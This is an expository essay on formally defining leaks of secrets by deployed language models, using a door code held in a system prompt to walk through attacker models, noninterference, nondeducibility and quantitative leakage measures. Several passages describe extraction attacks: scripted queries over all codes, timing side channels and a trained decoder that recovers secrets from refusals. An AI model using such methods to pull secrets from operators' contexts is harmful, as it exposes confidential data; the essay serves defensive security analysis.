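# What counts as a leak by a deployed language model, given what an attacker can infer

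## The secrets, the users and the attacker

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. Software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. A business that deploys a model as an assistant, called the operator, writes instructions for it, may connect it to files or email, and lets users (employees or customers) type questions. The model's context is all the text it receives when it produces an answer, which usually includes much more than the user typed.

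Some of that extra text may be information that a given user is not entitled to learn. Such information is a secret from that user, and what a user is entitled to learn from the system is that user's privilege. Loosely, a leak happens when a low-privilege user learns a secret through the system, but "learns" can mean several things. The user might read the secret in an answer, work it out from an answer and something they already knew, or collect several hundred answers and look for a statistical pattern.

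Suppose a company runs an assistant for its staff. The system prompt, which is text the operator places before the user's messages and users normally don't see, contains a four-digit code for the archive room door. Only archivists may have the code, and the system prompt instructs the assistant not to give it to other staff.

### Where the secrets sit

A door code is fairly typical of what a system prompt contains. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in the OpenAI paper *The Instruction Hierarchy*, write that a system prompt may contain business logic, safety instructions and private information such as passwords. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, however, cite guidance for software developers from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) that access keys and database credentials do not belong in a system prompt, and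 that nobody should treat the prompt as a secret or as a security control.

Not everything in a system prompt has to be secret. Wallace and colleagues wanted their models to refuse requests for the prompt's full text or a key inside it, but still answer plain questions, such as whether the assistant has a web browser. The archive assistant can presumably tell anyone that the archive room has a code, but it must not reveal the digits.

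As the assistant works, the rest of the context fills up with the conversation, documents it retrieves, results from tools such as a mailbox, and notes from earlier sessions. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, list calendars, credentials, health records and financial data as material a useful assistant has to hold. They also point out that assistants routinely pass their output to third parties, for example in emails, so the person who learns the secret may be someone who has never used the assistant. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives such an example, in which a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation and an email then arrives that may, depending on the rest of the context, amount to a request for those details.

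Secrets can also sit in the weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model turns text into probabilities. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, count the confidentiality of sensitive training data among the things AI security must protect, since attackers may extract such data from a model or infer facts about it. Removing a fact from the weights is much harder than deleting a door code from a system prompt. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, argue that hiding training data from a model's users works against the model's usefulness. They recommend that developers either keep private data out of the training corpus or let only authorised users see the outputs of a model trained on it.

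### What the role labels do

An application passes the context to the model as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or tool. The list becomes one sequence, in which special tokens mark where each message begins and what role it has. The model computes the next token from the whole sequence, including the door code, and nothing inside the model checks the user's privilege first.

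*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares language models with databases. A developer who writes database queries in the right form can guarantee that the database engine never runs data as an instruction. Language models offer no such guarantee, because they only predict the next token. Measures that mark some text as instructions and other text as data add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

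The labels have an effect because of training. Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank text from third parties. They generated conversations in which a lower-ranked message conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and trained the model towards the answer it would have given without the lower-ranked message. Where no such answer made sense, they trained it to refuse. For requests to reveal the system message, the target answers read as though the model had no access to one. They also trained on harmless lower-ranked requests, so that the model would not learn to ignore users altogether.

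OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a later method that uses reinforcement learning. Developers write simple conversations in which a lower-ranked message conflicts with a higher-ranked rule. A short script checks whether the model's answer followed the rule, and training rewards the answers that did. Ordinary training data probably help too. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) observes that answers in training conversations almost always follow the system prompt, so training on them strengthens the habit even when nobody intends it.

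A model's habit of giving the system role priority can fail. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, that models in production do not yet fully match it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) ran a more direct test in *Position, Role or Label?*. They gave models conflicting instructions and kept the wording fixed while changing how each instruction arrived. They sent the operator's instruction sometimes as a real system message and sometimes as labelled text in a user message. If the system role were a barrier, the operator's instruction should win whenever it had that role. Instead, it usually lost to a later instruction in some model families and usually won in another. The conflicts concerned matters like file locations and output formats, and the tests covered only open-weight models, so the study shows how role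 labels work but not how often any commercial assistant gives up a password. One explanation, from Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, is that models infer a text's role largely from its style.

Even if the training worked perfectly and the archive assistant never followed a receptionist's request for the code, the code would still be in the context from which the model computes every answer she gets. An instruction hierarchy determines which instruction the model follows when instructions conflict, but it doesn't remove the secret from the context, so any answer might in principle vary with the code.

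The word "privilege" can mislead here, because papers on the instruction hierarchy use it for the rank of a message, whereas the privilege that matters for leaks belongs to a person. The archivist and the receptionist both write user messages, which have equal rank, but only one of them is allowed to have the code.

### Access, observation and inference model

Cryptography had a similar problem. According to Villa and colleagues, early designers argued informally that their algorithms were secure, and people believed them until somebody found an attack. Cryptographers responded by defining security as a game against an adversary with stated capabilities, and by calling a system secure only relative to that game.

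For a language model the attacker's capabilities divide naturally into three parts. Access covers which prompts the attacker may send and how many. It also covers anything else the attacker can touch, such as a document that the assistant will later retrieve, or a separate copy of the same model to practise on. Observation is everything the attacker can see of the system's behaviour: the text, but also whether the assistant refused, how long the answer was, how it was laid out and how quickly it came. The inference model is what the attacker can do with those observations, and it consists of the prior knowledge, the reasoning rules and the computing power that one assumes the attacker brings. (The field also calls the act of running a trained model "inference", which has nothing to do with this.)

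Fairoze and colleagues specify what their attacker can do, see and know. The attacker chooses a fixed number of prompts from an allowed set and can experiment with the same public model beforehand. The attacker sees the sampled text that any paying customer would get, without the probabilities behind it. The attacker knows which model is in use, what kind of context it holds and how long the secret is, but does not need the exact system prompt. Because these assumptions are explicit, it is worth debating whether such an attacker is realistic.

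A security officer at the company might report that the archive assistant does not leak the code, because a tester asked for it twenty times, in various ways, and it refused every time. Her claim is true for someone who asks twenty questions, looks only at the words of the replies and knows nothing about the archive room. But an employee with a script could ask about all ten thousand possible codes and look for the one reply that differs. Another might notice a difference in the timing of the replies, which the tester never recorded. A third might have worked in the archive last year. The officer's claim could hold for her tester and fail for any of these employees, even though the assistant is the same. We can't tell whether the claim is true until someone specifies what access, observation and inference model it assumes.

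### One refusal, three attackers

A single reply is enough to show this. When an employee asks for the code, the assistant refuses politely and even helpfully: "I'm sorry, I can't share the archive-room code. It hasn't changed since the spring, so any of the archivists can help you."

Suppose the employee is the receptionist, and she only reads the reply. It doesn't state, paraphrase or hint at any digit, so she has learned nothing she was not supposed to. Many tests of language models assume an attacker like her. According to Fairoze and colleagues, the judges in existing privacy benchmarks inspect only the text of an answer, checking whether it states the secret word for word, paraphrases it or directly implies it. Such a judge would pass this reply, which is the correct result when the attacker is the receptionist.

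Suppose instead that the employee is a former archivist who moved to the sales department in June. She remembers the spring code but is no longer entitled to the current one, and until she read the assistant's reply she did not know whether the two codes were the same. Now she can open the door. The secret was the code that works today, and she learned it from the reply, even though the reply gave her no digits she did not already have.

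The remaining attacker is a contractor who has never known any archive code, so he learns nothing from the remark about the spring. However, he has collected several hundred of the assistant's answers, most of them to ordinary requests about meetings and travel, and he adds the refusal to them. He has also built a decoder, a program trained to guess a secret from a language model's answers, by running the same model with codes he chose and recording its answers. For him, the refusal is another sample of word choice and length, which may or may not differ slightly when the code starts with a 7. Fairoze and colleagues recovered secrets in this way from models that refused every direct request.

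If the operator removes the sentence about the spring, the former archivist has to go back to guessing. Nothing changes for the receptionist, who had learned nothing. The contractor's chances hardly change, because he was never relying on that sentence.

### Literal and inferential disclosure

A disclosure is literal if the secret appears in the output, verbatim or in a recognisable paraphrase. It is inferential if the secret does not appear but an attacker with a stated inference model can learn it from the output. The refusal above disclosed the code inferentially to the former archivist, and perhaps contributed to an inferential disclosure to the contractor, but it disclosed nothing literally.

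*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) draws nearly the same distinction between two kinds of attacker. Security adversaries try to force a particular forbidden output, and one can judge their success by checking whether the output belongs to the forbidden set. Inferential adversaries want knowledge, and one measures their success by how far the model's answers moved them from their prior beliefs. The paper is about hazardous knowledge rather than an operator's secrets, but the distinction carries over with little adjustment. It also explains why the prior belief has to be part of the definition, since we can't tell what the former archivist learned from the reply without knowing what she believed before it.

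The two definitions make the line look sharper than it is, because whether a secret is "recognisable" depends on the reader. In their audit, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues counted a secret as captured only when the exact string appeared in a response. This test is objective, but it would miss a code spelled out in words, which any human reader would spot. Their system prompt also forbade the model to give the secret away through translation, metaphor or riddles. A riddle whose answer is the door code would be an inferential disclosure only to people who can solve it. An operator who doesn't want to rely on staff being unable to infer the code can require noninterference, a stricter condition under which changing the code must change nothing that an ordinary employee can observe.

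Whether an output is a leak is a separate question from whether it is harmful. Four digits are innocuous text, and a filter for abuse or instructions for violence would normally let them through. But the same digits are a correct answer when the archivist asks and a leak when the receptionist does. An assistant could also insult the receptionist without disclosing anything. Qi and colleagues describe this as a distinction between safety, which concerns harm that a system does to the world around it, and security, which concerns protecting the system and what it holds from people who mean to exploit it.

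They also observe that accidents and attacks need to be counted differently. For accidents, it makes sense to estimate how often a failure occurs in normal use. If the archive assistant revealed the code by chance in one conversation in a million, the company might accept that risk. But an attacker who finds out what triggers the failure can produce it every time, so the rate across everyone else's conversations is a poor measure of the risk.

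## Leaks an attacker can deduce with certainty

In the 1980s, computer scientists developed exact definitions of a leak for computers shared by people with different security clearances. Under some definitions, a system leaks if changing the secret changes anything a low-privilege user can see, while under others it leaks if what she sees lets her rule out any possible value of the secret. The two kinds of definition usually agree for simple systems, but they differ for a language model, and also for an attacker who knows how the company picks its door codes.

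### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, described a computer as a state machine: users issue commands, commands change the machine's state, and the state determines what each user sees. A group of users G does not interfere with another group H if nothing that G does affects what H sees. To make this exact, they took an arbitrary sequence of commands w, deleted every command that came from G, and required every user u in H to see the same output either way:

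output to u after w = output to u after w without G's commands

Suppose the facilities manager types a new door code into the archive assistant's settings. Under this definition, the receptionist must get exactly the replies she would have got if he had typed nothing. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that does not exist at the start. If the commands that create and edit it do not interfere with a user, the system will always report to that user that there is no such file. The definition hides even the existence of the secret, which is more than the company needs, since staff are allowed to know that the archive room has a code.

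Later authors usually compare two runs that have different secrets. According to Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez (2013), noninterference relates all runs whose secrets may differ but whose other input is identical, and it requires an observer to be unable to distinguish them. Let x be all the input that isn't secret, including the user's questions. Let s and s′ be two possible secrets, and let O(x, s) be everything the low-privilege user can observe. Then noninterference is the condition

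O(x, s) = O(x, s′) for all x, s and s′

There is a code in both runs, so the assistant is free to mention that one exists.

Because the condition compares two runs, nobody can check it by reading a single conversation. Suppose an assistant answers every request for the code with "7314", whatever the code is. In a week when the code is 7314, the transcript shows the receptionist receiving the correct code, and a test that searches for the string would report a literal disclosure. But she would have read the same digits in any other week, so she learns nothing about the code from them. Now suppose an assistant replies "I can't share that" when the code is below 5000 and "I'm not able to share that" otherwise. Both replies look innocent, but someone who knows the pattern can rule out half the codes from either one.

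Clarkson and Schneider coined the word "hyperproperty" for a condition that a set of runs meets or fails as a whole. In *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) point out that standard program-checking tools can't verify such conditions directly, because they consider one run at a time. They built a prototype that compares runs, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the program, and they call the method impractical for real-world programs. It is hard to see how anyone would apply it to a large language model. An operator can instead run the same assistant with different codes and compare the answers, which may reveal a leak but can't prove that there is none.

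The result also depends on what O includes. Clarkson and colleagues describe a program that counts down from a secret number to zero and prints nothing. An observer who sees only the printed output can't distinguish any two secrets, but one who also times the program can, because larger numbers take longer. Likewise, an assistant that words its refusals identically for every code might still take slightly longer to refuse for some codes than for others.

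### A model that samples

Goguen and Meseguer's machine is deterministic, but the software around a language model usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The receptionist may ask the same question twice and get refusals worded differently, even though the code hasn't changed. If noninterference required equal outputs, the assistant would fail even if it held no secret.

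The natural repair is to compare the probabilities of answers. For all x, s and s′, and for every observation o,

Pr(o | x, s) = Pr(o | x, s′)

In a conversation, o is the whole transcript, plus the timing and anything else the user can record, and x includes how she chooses each question based on the earlier replies.

Bayes' rule shows what this achieves. Suppose the attacker starts with a probability p(s) for each possible code, and suppose that x is itself no clue to the code. After she observes o, her probability for s is

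p(s) · Pr(o | x, s) / Pr(o | x)

If Pr(o | x, s) is the same for every s, it equals Pr(o | x), so the two cancel and the attacker is left with p(s), which is what she believed before. Claude Shannon required the same of a perfect cipher in 1949. Since o may be a transcript of any length, she learns nothing about s however many answers it contains.

The condition is extremely strict. The model computes the probability of each token from the whole context, so changing one digit of the code will almost certainly alter some probabilities, even if only in the ninth decimal place. An assistant with the code in its context therefore almost certainly fails noninterference, whether or not any attacker could notice the difference. An operator can meet the condition by keeping the code out of the context when the receptionist is asking. If that isn't possible, it is useful to measure how large the differences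 are, either as an attacker's advantage or in bits.

An attacker can also control randomness. Clarkson and colleagues describe a program that outputs either the secret bit, a zero, or a one, without specifying how it chooses among the three. They say this may be acceptable if the output is uniformly random, but an adversary who can influence the choice could make the program reveal the bit. Some model providers let customers adjust how randomly the model samples, and for those customers the setting belongs in x.

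### Nondeducibility

In 1986 David Sutherland defined secrecy by what an observer can rule out. Halpern and O'Neill (2018), in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, restate his definition, which has come to be known as nondeducibility. It starts from a set of possible worlds, each of which is one complete way that things could have gone. In each world w there is a secret, g(w), and something that the low-privilege user sees, h(w). No information flows from g to h if, for any two worlds w and w′, there is a world w″ such that

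g(w″) = g(w) and h(w″) = h(w′)

In other words, for any secret and any observation that each occur in some world, there is a world that contains both. For the archive, all ten thousand codes must remain possible whatever reply the receptionist gets. The assistant with two wordings for its refusals fails this condition, because each wording rules out five thousand codes.

But an assistant can pass this test and still give the code away. Suppose that, when asked, the assistant states the true code 90% of the time and a code drawn at random from all ten thousand the rest of the time. The receptionist asks and reads "4821". She can't rule out any code, since 4821 might be one of the random answers, so nondeducibility holds.

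Halpern and O'Neill analyse a system with the same structure, in which Bob types a word that appears on Alice's screen unless a cosmic ray strikes and replaces it with a random one. If there are n equally likely words and a ray strikes with probability ε, Alice's probability that the word she sees is the true one is

1 − ε(n − 1)/n

With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 0.90001, so the receptionist's probability for 4821 rises from one in ten thousand to slightly over 90% after she asks. The probability of each other code drops to one in a hundred thousand. Nondeducibility still holds, because it only requires that these probabilities not be zero. If she asks again, and the second answer is independent and also "4821", the chance that the code is something else falls to roughly one in 800,000, but she still can't rule out any code.

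This weakness is much worse for language models, which normally give every token in the vocabulary some probability above zero. Unless the surrounding software discards unlikely tokens before it picks one, any text can follow any context, so any answer is possible with any code. If the attacker sees only the text, such an assistant satisfies nondeducibility even if it recites the code practically every time someone asks, so the definition rules out almost nothing for sampled text.

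Halpern and O'Neill's remedy is to use probabilities. They require the probability of each possible state of the secret to be the same whatever the low-privilege user observes, so that no reply makes 4821 more likely than another reply would. The random-code assistant does not meet this requirement.

### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

*Specifying Confidentiality* (Pucella, 2004), a survey of such definitions, argues that they share the intuition that the attacker must not know anything about the confidential data. Pucella borrows an account of knowledge from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. Suppose you see Alice kill Bob in the library with a poker, but you don't notice the weapon. In some worlds that fit what you saw, she used a poker, and in others a brick. She is a murderer in all of them, so you know that she is a murderer, but you don't know that she used a poker.

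Formally, a fact S is the set of worlds in which it is true. Let K(w) be the set of worlds that the attacker can't distinguish from the actual world w, given her observations. She knows S if K(w) ⊆ S, that is, if S is true in all of those worlds.

Halpern and O'Neill proved that defining leaks by what the attacker knows is equivalent to defining them by which secret values the attacker can rule out. The attacker can never rule out any value if and only if they never know a fact that depends only on the secret, apart from facts that hold in every world. Such facts include "the code isn't 0000" and "the first digit is odd". The definition based on knowledge is easier to adapt, because an operator can list the facts that matter and require only that low-privilege users never know those.

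It also shows how a single background fact can turn a harmless answer into a leak. Suppose the receptionist asks when somebody last changed the archive code, and the assistant correctly replies, "On 5 October." For simplicity, suppose a world is a code paired with a date, and any code can go with any date. With 10,000 codes and 366 dates, there are 3,660,000 worlds. The answer eliminates every world with another date and leaves 10,000, one for each code, so the receptionist learns nothing about the code.

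Now suppose she also knows that the facilities manager always sets the code to the day and month of the change. This rules out every world in which the code and the date disagree, so she begins with 366 worlds instead of 3,660,000. The assistant's answer eliminates all but one, in which the code is 0510, and she can open the door. Her knowledge of the manager's habit had already reduced the possible codes from 10,000 to 366 before the assistant replied, so the answer accounts only for the reduction from 366 to one.

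The two-run form of noninterference does not classify this reply as a leak if the date is an ordinary input that anyone may learn, and therefore part of x. When the date stays fixed at 5 October and the code changes from 0510 to 4821, the assistant still replies "On 5 October," so the code has no influence on the reply. The receptionist can work out the code only because one decision by the manager determined both the code and the date. McLean makes this kind of distinction in *Security Models and Information Flow*, arguing that nondeducibility is a theory of information sharing and not of information flow. Goguen and Meseguer state at the outset that their approach does not cover breaches in which someone infers unauthorised information, logically or statistically, from information they are authorised to have.

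Under noninterference, there was no leak, which is a sensible answer if the question is whether the assistant handled the code badly. But to determine whether the receptionist can now open the door, the company has to include the manager's habit in the inference model. The receptionist can open it, so by this standard there was a leak. I expect most companies to care more about who can open the door than about how the assistant handled the code.

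This reasoning assumes that the assistant's answer is true. Language models make mistakes, and if some of the worlds are ones in which the assistant gives the wrong date, the receptionist doesn't strictly know the code, although 0510 is still the obvious code to try. The former archivist made the same assumption on reading that the code hadn't changed since the spring. Whether an attacker can deduce something with certainty always depends on which worlds the analyst includes.

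The other assumption is about how much the attacker remembers. Halpern and O'Neill show that a system can seem secure only because the attacker forgets something before it becomes useful, and they recommend proving secrecy against attackers who remember everything. Their recommendation is right for a chat assistant, because anyone can save a transcript.

### Knowledge relative to an algorithm

On Hintikka's account, anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Logicians call this logical omniscience, and it makes the attacker unrealistically clever. Suppose she intercepts an encrypted message but doesn't have the key. If each encrypted message has only one possible content, that content is the same in every world compatible with what she intercepted, so by Hintikka's definition she knows it, even if she would need centuries of computing to read the message.

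The standard model of an attacker in security protocol analysis, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao introduced in 1983, has the opposite fault. A Dolev–Yao attacker can compose messages, take them apart, replay them, and decrypt them if she has the key, but she can't break encryption any other way or use knowledge of the particular protocol. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* (Halpern and Pucella, 2012) illustrates this limitation with the Duck-Duck-Goose protocol, in which someone transmits a secret key one bit at a time. An eavesdropper who knows the protocol can write down the bits and obtain the key, but a Dolev–Yao attacker can't, because none of her rules lets her infer that the bits make up a key.

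If we try to fix this by adding a rule that lets her join bits into keys, she can build every possible key and decrypt everything as soon as she has received one 0 and one 1. Similarly, the receptionist can write down all ten thousand door codes, but she doesn't know which one is correct.

Halpern and Pucella's solution is to give each attacker an algorithm, A. Its inputs are a fact φ and the attacker's local state ℓ, which holds whatever she knew at the start and everything she has seen since. It returns "Yes", "No" or "?", where "?" means that it couldn't work out the answer with the resources it has. The attacker explicitly knows φ if

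A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes"

For the Duck-Duck-Goose eavesdropper, A returns "Yes" once the recorded bits form the whole key, and "?" until then. To analyse a cleverer attacker, one replaces the algorithm and keeps the rest of the logic. Halpern and Pucella also keep the older notion of knowledge and use it to define soundness. An algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" only if φ holds in every world compatible with ℓ, and "No" only if it does not.

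This states an inference model precisely. For the receptionist who only reads, A searches the replies for a statement of the code. For the former archivist, ℓ also contains the spring code, and A can combine it with a remark that nothing has changed. In the example of the date, A needs little more than the manager's habit and a rule for writing a date as four digits. None of these algorithms needs much computing power, so the stronger attacker need not be the one with the bigger computer.

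Limits on computing power are also a poor defence for a secret as short as a door code. Halpern and Pucella describe an attacker, first proposed by Gavin Lowe, who can make guesses and check them. A server sends a user a random number, the user encrypts it with her password and sends it back, and an eavesdropper records both messages. He can then encrypt the same number with one candidate password after another, without contacting the server, until the result matches the user's reply. If an assistant put a scrambled version of the archive code in an answer, an employee who knew the scrambling method could find the code in at most ten thousand attempts.

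A result about one algorithm does not limit what a better one could do. Cryptographers therefore consider every attacker whose computations take a feasible amount of time. Pucella explains that they count an encryption scheme as secure if no such attacker can noticeably distinguish the encryptions of two different messages, even if he already knows that the message is one of those two. Halpern and Pucella's framework can also represent a whole class of attackers. Testing the archive assistant against one decoder gives its operator a much weaker result, which may not hold against another.

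The contractor's decoder doesn't fit the definition of soundness, because it returns its best guess at the code and is sometimes wrong. Halpern and Pucella allow algorithms that make mistakes, but then a "Yes" doesn't guarantee that the fact is true, and the company would want to know how often a "Yes" is correct.

### Permission to release something

Many useful systems have to violate noninterference. The standard example is a program that checks passwords, such as the keypad on the archive door. Suppose an employee types 4821. The door opens if the code is 4821 and stays shut if the code is 7314, so what the employee observes depends on the secret, which violates noninterference. To satisfy it, the keypad would have to respond the same way whatever the secret code was, which would make it useless as a lock. Even when the door stays shut, the employee learns that the code isn't 4821.

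Security researchers call the solution declassification, which means stating explicitly that the system may release a particular piece of information and forbidding it to release anything else. Clarkson and colleagues write such a policy for a password checker by comparing fewer pairs of runs. Let check(x, s) be the permitted information, namely whether the guess in x matches the code s. For all x, s and s′, the condition becomes

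if check(x, s) = check(x, s′), then O(x, s) = O(x, s′)

If the employee types 4821, he is wrong whether the code is 7314 or 4822, so he must observe the same thing in both cases. The keypad may reject the guess, but it must not indicate that he was close or take longer to reject it because three digits were right.

Finkbeiner and colleagues' version suits a system with several kinds of user. Two runs must produce the same output until something permits a difference, such as the user having logged in. For the archive assistant, the condition would be that the user has logged in as an archivist. The archivist can then have the code while it stays secret from the receptionist. Some designs for AI agents try to enforce rules of this kind by labelling data and tracking where it goes. Goguen and Meseguer's paper already contains a conditional form of noninterference, intended to cover cases such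 as the release of declassified information. With the knowledge-based definition, as Halpern and O'Neill note, declassifying a fact means removing it from the list of facts that the attacker must not know.

Choosing the right permission is harder than writing the formula. Clarkson and colleagues' policy covers a single password attempt. An employee with a script could use the same permission ten thousand times and learn the code, even though the company had agreed to each response. A policy for the keypad therefore has to limit the number of guesses. With five guesses, someone who starts with no information has a five in ten thousand chance of finding the code. Pucella observes that a realistic policy should probably also allow some timing information to escape, but that it isn't obvious how to separate this from the timing information an attacker exploits.

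A policy can also allow the assistant to reveal more than its author realised. The company might let the assistant tell anyone when the archive code last changed, perhaps so that staff know when to ask for the new one. Even if the assistant followed this policy perfectly, it would reveal the code to every employee who knows how the facilities manager chooses it. Testing the assistant alone would not uncover this leak, because the leak depends on the manager's method.

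## Leaks that shift an attacker's probabilities

An attacker rarely needs certainty. If a conversation with the archive assistant raised the receptionist's chance of opening the door from one in ten thousand to one in ten, the company would want to know, even if she still couldn't rule out any of the codes. Quantitative information flow is the field that measures how much a program reveals about its secrets. Its researchers compare an attacker's prior, the probability she gives each possible secret before observing the system, with her posterior, the probability she gives it after applying Bayes' rule to what she saw.

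An attacker's background knowledge goes into the prior. Phan (2015), in *Model Counting Modulo Theories*, a thesis on measuring leaks automatically, uses the example of a password. Someone with no information treats every possible string as equally likely, while someone who knows that the victim tends to use his daughter's name gives "Alice" a probability close to 1. The leak is then a subtraction:

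leakage = initial uncertainty − remaining uncertainty

This leaves open how to measure uncertainty, and two reasonable choices can differ by a factor of several hundred on the same reply.

### Shannon leakage

The older choice is Claude Shannon's entropy. If the attacker gives secret s the probability p(s), her uncertainty in bits is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The entropy H(S) of a secret code S is roughly the number of yes/no questions an attacker would need, on average, to identify the code if she could ask any questions she liked. It is 13.3 bits for ten thousand equally likely codes and zero for a code she already knows. H(S | O) is the entropy that remains after she sees the model's reply O, averaged over all the replies she might get. The Shannon leakage is H(S) − H(S | O), also known as the mutual information between the secret and the reply.

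Under this measure, the assistant that states the true code 90% of the time and a random one otherwise does leak, even though it satisfies nondeducibility. One answer from it leaks about 11.5 of the code's 13.3 bits. David Clark, Sebastian Hunt and Pasquale Malacaria proved that a deterministic program has zero Shannon leakage exactly when it satisfies noninterference.

Now suppose an employee asks whether the code is 4821, and the assistant truthfully answers yes or no. With probability 1 in 10,000 the answer is yes, and all 13.3 bits of uncertainty disappear. Otherwise the answer is no, 9,999 codes remain, and her uncertainty falls by about 0.00014 bits. The average is

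(1/10,000) × 13.3 + (9,999/10,000) × 0.00014 ≈ 0.0015 bits

The company may have reason to worry even though this figure is small. Geoffrey Smith argued in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) that figures like this are a poor guide to whether an attacker can guess the secret. His examples use binary numbers, but similar ones can be built for the door code. Suppose one assistant recites the code whenever it is a multiple of eight and refuses otherwise, while a second always tells staff which quarter of the range from 0000 to 9999 the code lies in. The first leaks 1.83 bits by Shannon's measure and the second leaks 2, so the first looks slightly safer. But an employee who gets one try at the keypad will open the door 12.5% of the time after talking to the first assistant, and 0.04% of the time after talking to the second. With longer secrets, the ratio between these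 two success rates can grow without limit.

### Min-entropy leakage

Smith's remedy was to start from the thing he wanted to bound, which is the attacker's chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try. Before she observes anything, her best guess is the most probable secret, and her chance of success is that secret's probability. Afterwards she picks the most probable secret given the reply, and her chance of success is the average over replies. The min-entropy leakage is

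log₂ (chance after observing / chance before observing)

For the question about 4821, the chance before is 1 in 10,000. Afterwards she wins if the answer was yes, which happens 1 time in 10,000. If it was no, she picks one of the 9,999 remaining codes, so her total chance is

1/10,000 + (9,999/10,000) × (1/9,999) = 2/10,000

Her chance has doubled, so the leak is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. By Shannon's measure it was 0.0015 bits.

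Both figures are correct, but they describe different attackers. Min-entropy leakage applies to someone who gets one guess at the secret. Shannon leakage applies to someone who can keep asking questions, and measures how much closer each answer brings her to the secret. Phan compares a program that tells users whether their guess equals the secret with one that tells them whether the secret is at least as large as their guess. For a user who starts at 5000, both leak 1 bit of min-entropy, because each program's answer doubles, on average, her chance of guessing the secret in one try. By Shannon's measure, the comparison leaks 1 bit and the equality check leaks 0.0015. The Shannon figures better reflect what happens if she keeps asking, since she can find the secret in at most 14 comparisons by halving the range each time, but may need 9,999 equality checks.

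Malacaria (2011), in *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow*, pointed out that Smith's examples depend on a prior in which all secrets are equally likely. An employee who already knew that the door code isn't a multiple of eight would learn nothing from the reciting assistant, so for her the other assistant leaks more. Malacaria proved that the measures agree on how to rank deterministic programs if the ranking has to hold under every prior. One program then leaks at least as much as another by Shannon's measure exactly when it gives the attacker at least as good a chance of guessing the secret in any number of guesses. He also questioned whether an analysis of a program should depend on something outside it, such as how people choose the secret. That is a fair objection when comparing programs in general, but the company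 has one archive door, a facilities manager with particular habits, and employees who may know those habits, so it needs a figure for a stated prior.

### What the attacker wants

Min-entropy has since become the consensus definition, according to Aarhus University's lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025). But Smith doubted that any single number could cover every threat. The reciting assistant and one that always narrows the code to eight possibilities have almost identical min-entropy leakage, because each gives an employee about a one-in-eight chance in a single try. If the keypad allows five tries, she succeeds 62.5% of the time with the narrowing assistant and still only about 12.5% with the reciting one. If a wrong code sets off an alarm, the reciting assistant may be the more dangerous, because she can tell when it is safe to try.

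*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) makes the attacker's aim an explicit part of the measure. The attacker chooses an action w, and a gain function g(w, s) gives its value, between 0 and 1, when the secret is s. The measure compares her expected gain with and without the observation, assuming she picks the best action in each case. If g is 1 for the correct code and 0 for any other, the result is Smith's measure. Other gain functions describe an attacker who wants only part of the secret, some property of it, or a value close to it, or who has several tries.

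The former archivist shows why this matters. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the spring code still works, and otherwise considers the other 9,999 codes equally likely. She asks whether the code has changed since the spring, and the assistant answers truthfully. By Shannon's measure she learns exactly 1 bit. By min-entropy she learns about 0.00014 bits, because she would have tried the spring code anyway, and it opens the door in the same cases whether or not she asked. Now add the alarm. Let her gain be 1 if the door opens, 0 if the alarm sounds, and 0.5 if she walks away. Before asking, she can expect 0.5 whether she tries the spring code or leaves. After asking, she tries it if it hasn't changed and leaves if it has, so her expected gain is

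0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The answer is worth a good deal to her, and the one-guess measure almost entirely misses it.

An operator can't list everything an attacker might want, but a result from Alvim and colleagues helps. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) calls it the "miracle" theorem. It shows that the largest factor by which a system can raise a one-guess attacker's chance of success, over all priors, is also the most it can multiply an attacker's expected gain under any other gain function of this kind. A truthful yes/no answer can at most double a one-guess attacker's chance, so it can at most double any attacker's expected gain, whatever they want and whatever they believed beforehand. The guarantee is much weaker for free text, because a language model can produce so many different replies that a bound based only on counting them would allow a single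 reply to reveal the whole code.

### Telling two secrets apart

Cryptographers often prefer to ask whether an attacker can distinguish two secrets. In the distinguishing game, the attacker names two door codes, s₀ and s₁. A referee tosses a fair coin and puts one of them in the assistant's context. The attacker questions the assistant, within whatever limits the company has set on access, and then says which code it holds. Her advantage is

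advantage = 2 × Pr(she is right) − 1

so it is 0 if she can only toss a coin and 1 if she is always right. For a fixed way of questioning the assistant, an attacker with unlimited computing power can achieve

½ Σ |Pr(o | s₀) − Pr(o | s₁)|

where the sum runs over every possible observation o. If this is zero for every pair of codes and every way of questioning, the assistant satisfies the probabilistic form of noninterference. A single pair isn't enough. The assistant that words its refusals differently for codes below 5000 gives an advantage of 1 if the codes are 4821 and 7314, and an advantage of 0 if they are 7314 and 7315.

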